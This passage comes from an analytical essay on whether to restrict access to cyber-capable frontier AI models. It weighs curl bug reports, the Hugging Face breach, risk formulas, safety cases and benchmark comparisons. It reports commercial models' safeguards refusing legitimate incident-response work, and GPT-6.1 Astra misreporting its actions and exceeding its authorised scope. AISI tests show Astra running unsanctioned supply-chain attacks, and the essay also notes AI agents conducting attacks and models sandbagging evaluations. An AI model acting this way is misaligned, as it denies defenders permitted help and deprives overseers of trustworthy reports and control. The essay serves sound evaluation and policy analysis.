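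Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities. He also dates the flood of high-quality security reports to about March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so outsiders were evidently finding real flaws with the models they already had.

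curl is a hard case because so many people and programs had already checked it. Its developers have rewritten the average line about four times, and they run fuzzers and conventional code analysers all the time. Stenberg himself points out that the first AI tools had more and easier bugs to find. A low count on such code may therefore reflect the state of the code more than the ability of the model.

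*Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of them credited to AISLE. Many of these were probably in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. This doesn't make AISLE's system better than Mythos, since many researchers had worked on curl for weeks and the Mythos result came from one scan. *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, June 2026) describes a closer comparison, in which an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models, and reported 22 issues. By the time Stenberg wrote, the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability, the same number as from the Mythos scan.

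In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. He doesn't know which model the service uses, and the project had by then adopted a stricter standard for what counts as a vulnerability. He thought someone else would probably have found the same problems if curl had not enrolled, which is the substitution argument applied to defence.

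Supporters of restriction can point to evidence from other software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, although a surge in spending may explain much of the increase. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite security researchers. Low severity is also less reassuring if a model can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported Mythos Preview could.

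### GPT-5.5 and the catastrophe that did not come

Another argument is that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview because OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public and no catastrophe followed. In early comparisons, the two models performed about equally well on a range of cyber tests.

The early comparisons were partly misleading. Epoch AI explains that some testers used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Glasswing partners received, and that several of the tests were nearly saturated. On harder tests, the partners' version was well ahead.

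Even if the two models had been equal, a few quiet weeks would be weak evidence. Suppose that releasing a model causes catastrophes at random, at an average rate of r per week. The chance of seeing none in t weeks is

P(none) = e^(−rt)

If a release caused an average of one catastrophe a year, there would still be an 89% chance of seeing none in the first six weeks, so a very harmful release would usually look harmless at first. At one a month, the chance falls to 25%. The lack of a catastrophe in six weeks is therefore evidence against predictions of immediate chaos, but hardly any evidence against a slower rise in serious attacks. Attackers also need time to adopt a new tool, and victims may not notice an intrusion for months.

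By July, the security company Sysdig had reported what it called the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. One attack is far from a catastrophe, and Forlini doesn't name the model behind it, but the attack makes it harder to argue from an absence of harm.

### What restriction costs defenders

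Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for reporting and handling software flaws, has made the best-known case that restrictions hurt defence. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she wrote in June, starts with the daily work of security teams, who find a flaw, fix it, then test the fix. An AI model needs the same knowledge to help with this work as to help an attacker, so she argues that a developer cannot remove the dangerous part without making the model worse at repair.

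Moussouris draws on her experience with the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on the export of weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", worded so broadly that they also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She was one of the US technical experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders. The precedent shows that a limit aimed at attackers can easily restrict defenders too, and that governments can repair a badly drafted limit, if slowly.

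After the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic re-released the model with more sensitive safeguards. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris quotes the company's admission that the safeguards would flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". She expects that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they will have to use the weaker Opus 4.8 when the safeguards flag their work.

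Supporters of restriction reply that defenders still get an answer to flagged requests, though a weaker one from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. Moussouris doesn't estimate how much weaker these answers are or how often the difference arises. She wants to abolish only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders or greatly raise computing costs. In June she wrote that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos "within months". That implies they had not matched them yet, and the restrictions were meant to provide a head start of some months.

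The Hugging Face breach in July gave opponents of restrictions a concrete example. To reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, the company's analysts needed to give an AI model large quantities of real attack commands. They first tried commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The analysts then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

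David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". The software developer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to supply them. (His business depends on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before.)

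The case is good evidence about refusals, but weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. The attacker was a group of OpenAI's own agents, running partly on an unreleased prototype, rather than a criminal who had found a substitute for a restricted model. Limits on public access therefore could not have stopped it. The analysts also only needed a model that could read the log, not one that could build exploits. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this, and Hugging Face says that AI analysis took hours where the work would usually take days. The refusals therefore delayed the investigation but did not prevent it. A company without the hardware or staff to run a large model itself might have fared much worse.

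Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. Supporters of restriction would add that there are programs that give vetted users access for this kind of work. But these programs only help companies that have already joined, since nobody can wait for an application to be approved during a break-in.

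### Access for a few large firms

Opponents also object to who gets access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Project Glasswing had roughly 50 partners in April and 150 in June, and notes that Mythos requires approval and "a hefty wallet". Small companies are targets too, and Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees.

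Supporters of restricted access reply that small companies benefit without using the model, because they run the partners' software. If Microsoft or the Linux developers repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. This is a good argument for giving access first to the makers of widely used software, but no partner will scan the code a company wrote itself. For that code, Axios reports, companies can defend themselves without the most advanced models, and some security firms sell systems that combine cheaper ones.

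Selective access also works only if the people selected actually receive it. Stenberg accepted an offer of Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, but he never received access. After some weeks, someone else ran the scan for him. He didn't much mind, because he had little time to experiment with the model.

Stenberg's lack of time suggests a limit to what wider access could achieve. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and he spent most of his working days on them. He asked for money to pay more developers. For such a project, another model that finds flaws adds to the queue unless it also reduces the work of checking and fixing them.

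## The case that benchmarks are the wrong evidence

Anthropic defended its decision by comparing 181 Firefox exploits with two, and AISLE responded that eight cheap models had all recognised the same flaw. Some researchers would say that neither comparison can settle whether to restrict a model, because restrictions are meant to prevent harm and several other things must happen before a high score translates into harm. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that comparing two models' scores gives a noisy indication of which is more capable but reveals little about either in absolute terms. Someone deciding about access needs to know whether the more capable model is dangerous, which can't be determined from a ranking.

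### From a score to a harm

Six links connect a test result to damage in the world.

| Link | What someone has to find out | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | Does the model solve the test? | Benchmarks |
| Real conditions | Does it also succeed against live, defended targets, with ordinary people using it? | Expert-led tests, trials with human users |
| Safeguards | How often does the released version still help an attacker? | Attempts to defeat the safeguards |
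| Users | Who would use it to do harm, and how many of them are there? | Threat models, incident records |
| Alternatives | How well would those people do without it? | Trials with a control group, tests of public models and older tools |
| Damage | What does a successful attack cost its victims? | Threat models, incident records |

A little algebra shows how the links combine. Suppose N people would attempt an attack. Each succeeds with probability q if the new model helps and with probability b using what they already have. The safeguards let a fraction f of them through, and the rest go back to their old tools. An attacker's chance of success after release is therefore fq + (1 − f)b, where before it was b. If each successful attack does damage D, the marginal risk of the release is

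marginal risk = N × f × (q − b) × D

The benchmark score does not appear in the formula. It is evidence about q, and it comes from test conditions.

Take two invented models and the same attackers, who succeed 10% of the time with their old tools. Model A raises that to 60%, but its classifiers stop 98% of them. Model B raises it only to 30%, but it is an open-weight model, so nothing stops anyone. Per attacker, A adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 successful attacks and B adds 0.2. The weaker model does 20 times as much harm. (The formula is too simple in at least one respect, since a release may also attract people who would never have tried, which raises N.)

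Both camps sensibly compare a restricted model with public ones to estimate q − b, but if both numbers come from a benchmark, their difference is only the gap on that benchmark. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the settings in which researchers test the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that the problem grows as testing moves from a model to a system and then to several agents, because each step adds new sources of variation. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, likewise consider many existing practices a poor fit for agents that act on their own over time. Most cyberattacks with AI would involve such agents.

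The last links are even further from what benchmarks cover. *Reality Check* (2025) separates first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate, from second-order effects, the long-term consequences of use. Capability tests can capture first-order effects. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) similarly criticize static benchmarks and short-term tests, and want the law to require continuing evaluation of systems in use.

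### What other evidence can show

A controlled trial of human uplift estimates q − b more directly. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task and ordinary tools, but give only one group the model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' success rates. This measurement includes the effects of problems that benchmarks leave out, such as users misreading good advice or not knowing what to ask. Researchers have tried this in biology, using a harmless task in place of the dangerous one.

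Trials have to be large to be informative. Suppose each group has 50 people, and 20% succeed with the model against 10% without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24, so the model may have made no difference. Recruiting several hundred skilled people for every new model would be slow and expensive.

Tests of safeguards estimate f. Testers attack the released version with jailbreaks and count how many work, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A few testers working for a week will probably find fewer jailbreaks than the public finds in a year, so their estimate of f will probably be too low. Capability tests require a different version of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safeguards on a commercial model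 can hide what it can do, so testers need a version without refusals to find its limits.

A threat model is a written account of who might attack, by what steps, and at which step they currently get stuck. It supplies estimates of N and D and shows which tests are relevant. For example, if a criminal gang already has more working exploits than it has time to use, a model that writes better ones would add little to the damage the gang does. Much of a threat model is guesswork, but critics can see the guesses and dispute them.

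Incident records are the only evidence here that documents actual damage. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a model is safe and need to be combined with incident reporting and monitoring after release. Incident records come too late for the first decision about a new model, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker used. They should be more useful for deciding when to lift a restriction, because by then comparable public models may have been on sale for months.

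### Safety cases

Each of these methods provides evidence about only some of the links, so someone has to combine the results. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way".

A developer might claim that selling a particular version of a model to the public will not noticeably increase successful cyberattacks. It could support this by arguing that the model lacks the necessary ability, that the safeguards stop nearly everyone who would misuse it, or that attackers gain nothing over their existing tools. Benchmark results are mainly relevant to the first argument. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench more or less rules out that argument for known flaws, so the case for releasing Astra has to rest on the other two.

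The phrase "in a given way" matters for decisions about access. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the definition to a particular context. A case for giving a model to Project Glasswing's partners could rely on contracts and on Anthropic's monitoring of a few dozen organisations. That argument would not cover selling the same model, with the same scores, to the public.

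A safety case also puts the burden on the developer to show that a release is safe enough. Opponents of restriction have reason to object, because a safety case can leave out what defenders lose while they wait for the release. A release could therefore fail the test and still prevent more harm than it caused.

OpenAI endorsed the approach on 28 September. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

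According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in its argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If a priority alert goes unanswered for too long during training, the run pauses automatically.

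These guidelines do not settle who may use a finished model. Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes OpenAI's caveat that they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI had gone somewhat further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as already introduced, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches customers.

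### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI also said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

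No capability score would have revealed this. The model had become better at complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to train a model that pushes through obstacles but stays inside its permitted scope. A benchmark that awards a point for each completed task usually doesn't measure whether the model stayed within that scope, so the trait that worried OpenAI may have raised the model's scores.

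Testers need a different kind of test to find such a fault. The UK's AISI had run one on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, as Eastern Eye recounts in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. AISI gave the model simulated security work and recorded whether it carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had sanctioned, for example by planting malicious code in open-source software. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. In some runs Astra kept attacking after the instructions had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. A capability test could have counted the same attack as a success. (AISI ran the test without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that the model may have suspected a simulation.)

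The fault also needs a different remedy. Vetting users makes sense if the danger is that criminals will misuse a model. It helps much less if the model exceeds its instructions, because an honest security team could give it a legitimate task and find that it had attacked somebody else. OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra and began to investigate the cause, rather than limiting the model to a list of trusted customers.

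Still, OpenAI found the problem by testing, so the episode counts against relying on capability scores but not against standardised tests in general. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the published account did not name the evaluations. Outsiders also have to rely on OpenAI's report of the results.

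### Access for evaluators

Outside evaluators could check such claims if developers gave them access. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised them access similar to what employees have. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states its objection in its title and raises the question of how to ensure that this access produces useful results. Even an evaluator with full access must still test something relevant and publish the results.

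Charnock and colleagues break the problem into access to the model, information about it, and time. AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with too little time may miss a dangerous ability that more attempts would have revealed, or exaggerate one because they could not repeat a surprising run.

Independence matters as well. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take developers' safety claims and try to verify or falsify them, which would suit safety cases well. Apollo also warns that the exercise "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. (It has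 been working to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the terms.)

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, applies similar concerns to the US government. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, sets up a classified test of cyber ability. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days with it before they release it to "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch mistakes. It makes two proposals:

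- The Department of Defense should appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres do not depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. Government agencies would keep the final decision.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, should publish criteria for who counts as a trusted partner. The order contains none.

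The first proposal would make the benchmark more reliable but still use it to trigger restrictions. The second deals more directly with the steps between a score and harm. Test results can be used to identify a model that needs careful handling, but not to decide which hospitals or power companies should have access to it.

### Benchmarks as a first screen

Defenders of benchmarks reply that the alternatives have much the same faults and take longer. OpenAI says that safety cases and its stricter evidence requirements slow its releases. A developer can rerun a benchmark on each new version of a model, but by the time a human trial ends, the model it tested may no longer be on sale.

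The alternatives also depend on developers' cooperation. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that their terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Tests of behaviour have also had problems with rigour. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which AISI researchers criticised many tests of covert misbehaviour for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions.

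Most of the alternatives start from a capability test anyway. Nobody would pay for a large uplift trial of a model that failed the easiest hacking puzzles. Developers' policy proposals have the same starting point. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules that are "capability-based". By December OpenAI had suggested a measure on which to base common thresholds, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to each of the n tokens that actually came next, then

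perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Perplexity is an even less direct measure of harm than a hacking test. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations and have developers show that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each threshold. Perplexity might still be useful as a signal that a model needs closer study.

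The formula for marginal risk supports using benchmarks as a screen. If a model cannot do a task even in easy test conditions, it is unlikely to help anyone do it in harder ones, so q is no higher than b and releasing the model adds almost no risk through that route. A low score can therefore be enough to stop investigating that danger, while a high score is only a reason to investigate further. The screen should have a low threshold, since a false alarm leads only to some further testing. Every model would also need a separate check of its behaviour, since that is where GPT-6.1 Astra's fault lay.

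A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that models increasingly recognise tests, and that some may deliberately underperform ("sandbagging"). Much of what researchers know about this behaviour comes from reading models' written reasoning, and outside evaluators often lack the access and time to look for it.

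## How large the gap between restricted and public models was

Two careful analyses of Claude Mythos Preview disagree about how far ahead it was. In May 2026, *How good is Mythos?*, a post on the blog Point Estimate, put the model 0.75 months ahead of the trend in cyber ability and level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public in April. In June, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead and GPT-5.5 about 3. If Point Estimate is right, a model with equal cyber ability was publicly available within weeks of Anthropic restricting Mythos Preview.

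The two analyses are compatible on GPT-5.5. Point Estimate's range extends to 4.8 months, and Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 1 to 5 months. They differ more on Mythos Preview, for which Point Estimate's range stops at 2.6 months and Epoch AI's interval runs from 3 to 13 months. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from something that affects Mythos Preview in particular.

By Epoch AI's figures, Mythos Preview had a score in early April that the trend predicted for early November, which put it about seven months ahead of the trend. Its lead over the best public model was smaller. GPT-5.5 had a score in late April that the trend predicted for late July, so Mythos Preview led it by three to four months of ordinary progress.

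### Turning a score into months

Point Estimate works on one benchmark at a time. Scores can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through raw percentages would eventually predict impossible results. The blog therefore converts each past best score p into its logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, a score of 90% has 2.2 and a score of 99% has 4.6. Point Estimate fits a straight line to the logits of the best scores before Mythos Preview, plotted by release date. If the line predicts L on the day a new model appears and rises by b each month, then

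months ahead = (logit(p) − L) / b

On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% (a logit of 1.59) and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% (1.50). Point Estimate found Mythos Preview almost exactly on the trend line and described this as the strongest evidence against a large jump, because the other cyber tests had too few earlier scores to rule one out.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which older scores are used for comparison. In April, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's CyberGym score with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI uses 74% for Opus 4.6, following a note in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7. The higher figure presumably comes from re-running Opus 4.6 with a better set-up. With that figure, Mythos Preview's apparent lead over Opus 4.6 falls from 16 percentage points to 9.

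To illustrate the effect on the gap in months, suppose that Opus 4.6 was exactly on the trend line in February and that the line rises by 0.15 logits a month. Two months passed between the models, so two months of progress, or 0.3 logits, must be subtracted from the jump.

| Score for Opus 4.6 | Jump in logits | Jump in months of progress | Months ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 67% | 0.88 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
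| 74% | 0.55 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

A revised score for one older model removes more than half of the new model's lead. If the line rises twice as fast, the same scores put Mythos Preview 0.9 months ahead or 0.2 months behind. (The revision may also overcorrect. Unless Anthropic re-ran Mythos Preview in the same way, the 9-point difference mixes two set-ups.)

The estimated lead also depends on the date chosen for Mythos Preview, as Point Estimate acknowledges. It dates other models from general release but Mythos Preview from its system card in April. Nobody outside the selected groups could use a model of that class until Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. Counting from June would subtract two months from either estimate, leaving Mythos Preview about 5 months ahead on Epoch AI's figures and slightly behind on Point Estimate's. April is the better date for judging the restriction because that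 is when Anthropic decided to restrict access.

### An early checkpoint and the April version

The preliminary version of Mythos Preview that some outside testers used was an early checkpoint, a copy saved during training, and was weaker than the April version given to Project Glasswing's partners. AISI and Microsoft, which supplied most of Point Estimate's cyber evidence, both tested the early checkpoint first. Microsoft's test has a model write rules for detecting attacks.

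The early checkpoint completed AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed Cooling Tower, a harder range built around industrial systems. GPT-5.5 had the same results on both ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. People who called the two models equal in early May were therefore right about the checkpoint AISI had tested, but Anthropic was restricting a different one.

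The early-checkpoint problem did not affect GPT-5.5, so the estimates for that model give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement the problem explains. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.5 is 1.6 months higher than Point Estimate's, which must come from differences in tests and method. For Mythos Preview, the two estimates differ by 6.25 months. If tests and method raised Epoch AI's estimate by the same 1.6 months, the remaining gap of about 4.6 months would come from the stronger checkpoint and from new tests on which Mythos Preview did unusually well. The intervals are wide, so this is only a guide to which cause is bigger.

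### Tests near their ceiling

AISI also has a suite of shorter hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. In February it calculated that the length of task a model could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, which is independent evidence that something unusual happened in April.

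AISI's results on these tasks are poor evidence about which model was better. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed its cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a task length. Axios's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on the general problem: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

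Much of the disagreement about Mythos Preview depends on whether CyberGym is saturated, which is itself disputed. Point Estimate treats the test as unsaturated because a score of 83% seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI suspects that hardly any room is left. Frontier models can crash the program in at least 95% of the tasks, but they get no credit if they do it through a flaw other than the one described. Epoch AI thinks the instructions don't make this restriction clear. *CyberGym* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, had already noted that agents sometimes triggered the wrong flaw. The missing 17 points may therefore be due more to misunderstood instructions than to a lack of hacking ability.

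A lower ceiling has a large effect on the logit. To account for it, divide each score by the highest achievable score before taking the logit:

| Highest achievable score | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Difference in logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.59 | 1.50 | 0.09 |
| 95% (Epoch AI's assumption) | 1.94 | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| 85% (for illustration) | 3.78 | 3.24 | 0.54 |

If the highest achievable score is 85% rather than 100%, the same 1.3 points count for six times as much. The slope of the trend line would change too, though scores far below the ceiling would move less. Until someone establishes how many CyberGym tasks a perfect model could pass, the near-tie is weak evidence of the size of the gap.

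### Tests with more room at the top

The two exploit-writing tests, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, came out in May, too late for Point Estimate's analysis.

In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), each model had two hours to exploit each of 898 flaws, with standard software defences off and the models' own safeguards disabled. Anthropic's restricted model exploited 157 flaws. The leading public models on 7 April, when Anthropic decided to restrict access, were GPT-5.4, which exploited 54, and Opus 4.6, which exploited 15. GPT-5.5, which came out later, exploited 120.

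| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | 83.1% | 81.8% | Point Estimate |
| ExploitGym, all flaws | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 | Wang and colleagues |
| Userspace programs | 107 of 520 | 71 of 520 | Wang and colleagues |
| V8 browser engine | 38 of 185 | 27 of 185 | Wang and colleagues |
| Linux kernel | 12 of 193 | 22 of 193 | Wang and colleagues |
| ExploitBench, code execution in the common harness | 18 of 41 | 0 of 41 | Lee and Brumley |

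If the two models were equally good, a difference as large as 157 to 120 would come up by chance a little under 2% of the time. GPT-5.5 trailed overall but exploited nearly twice as many flaws as the other model in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

The scoring rules may understate both models' abilities. Wang and colleagues credit an exploit only if it uses the flaw that the model was given, but an attacker would not care which flaw worked. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took control of the target in 226 tasks when exploits using other flaws are included. The time limit may also have held Mythos Preview back more than GPT-5.5, because Mythos Preview spent an average of 102 minutes on each task and GPT-5.5 spent 70.

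*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) limits models to 300 turns rather than a set time, because a slow connection to the developer's servers can lower a timed score. A turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. The benchmark also leaves all standard defences on. In this set-up, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, while none of the eight public models achieved it on any. (Anthropic's figure of 21 includes a variant in which the harness prompts the model to keep going.) GPT-5.5 came closest. It redirected the program's execution on one flaw, but achieved arbitrary code execution only when it used OpenAI's command-line tool.

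If two models were equally capable, an 18 to 0 split would occur by chance less than once in a million times. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials for both benchmarks, but it gave the ExploitBench transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results.

The defences probably explain why the lead was so much wider on ExploitBench. In V8, a sandbox confines the damage from a flaw to one region of memory, and a model that can't escape it gets no credit for code execution, whatever it achieves inside. A test that only credits hard tasks can make steady progress look sudden. Scott Alexander, whom thezvi quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*, gives the example of an AI that starts at an IQ of 100 and gains a point a year. On a test that only counts tasks requiring an IQ of 120, its score jumps from zero to full marks in year 20.

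The 18-to-0 result therefore doesn't prove that Mythos Preview was vastly more skilled than GPT-5.5. But thezvi replies that the high bar is sometimes what matters, and I think it clearly is for browser exploits, because an attack that stalls inside the sandbox is of little use to the attacker.

### Ten attempts per model

On AISI's ranges, the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, but a difference this size in so few attempts could be due to chance. If the models were equally good and the 9 successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). For Cooling Tower, where the split was 3 to 0, the figure is 21%.

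Combining the two ranges in a stratified test lowers the p-value to about 7%, which is suggestive but still above the usual 5% threshold. If the true success rates on The Last Ones were 60% and 30%, AISI would need about 40 attempts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI puts the cost of a full run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much, so 40 runs with it would cost about $17,000, which is not prohibitive.

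Average steps make better use of a small sample, because each attempt yields a number from 0 to 32 instead of a yes or no. On this measure Point Estimate found the early checkpoint slightly ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 almost exactly level with it. The averages also make the first complete attack look less abrupt, since Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt. But the steps differ in difficulty, and several attempts may stall at the same obstacle, so ten attempts contain far less information than 320 separate tests would. AISI adds that a stall may reflect poor planning over a long attack rather than weak hacking skill. (The ranges also lack active defenders, so neither measure describes success against a well-defended network.)

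These comparisons hold the number of tokens fixed. GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token, and Point Estimate expects it would have far outperformed the other model on an equal budget. A criminal with a limited budget would care more about performance per dollar than performance per token.

### Pooling the tests

Combining many tests reduces the noise from any one of them, but the two analyses combine them differently. Point Estimate takes the median number of months across its benchmarks. If a model is 1 month ahead on four tests and 12 months ahead on two, the median is 1 and the mean is 4.7. Using the median protects the estimate from a faulty test, but it also discards a real lead that shows up on only a few tests, as would likely happen if most of the tests were saturated.

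Epoch AI's index gives more credit for a high score on a hard test. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, which tests attacks on cryptocurrency programs. The ExploitGym result depends on Epoch AI's guess about what share of the flaws a model could possibly exploit, but the index barely changes for any guess of 50% or more.

The SCONE-Bench result looks less reliable. Epoch AI describes a benchmark of 405 programs and gives Mythos Preview 100%, based on a remark by Anthropic that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. In Cheng and colleagues' post, that remark refers to an updated set of only 12. A model with a true success rate of 75% would have about a 3% chance of exploiting all 12, and the newer set may be easier than the old one. Epoch AI doesn't report how far the index would fall without this score.

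In the other direction, Epoch AI also had to leave out Cooling Tower, the range that only Mythos Preview had completed, because AISI published no average number of steps for it.

Epoch AI's analysis is the better guide to the model that Anthropic restricted, because it used that version and included tests on which scores were not already near the maximum. The 7-month figure is uncertain, as its interval shows. The evidence for the model's lead over GPT-5.5 in building exploits against defended software is stronger and does not depend on a trend line.

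### General ability

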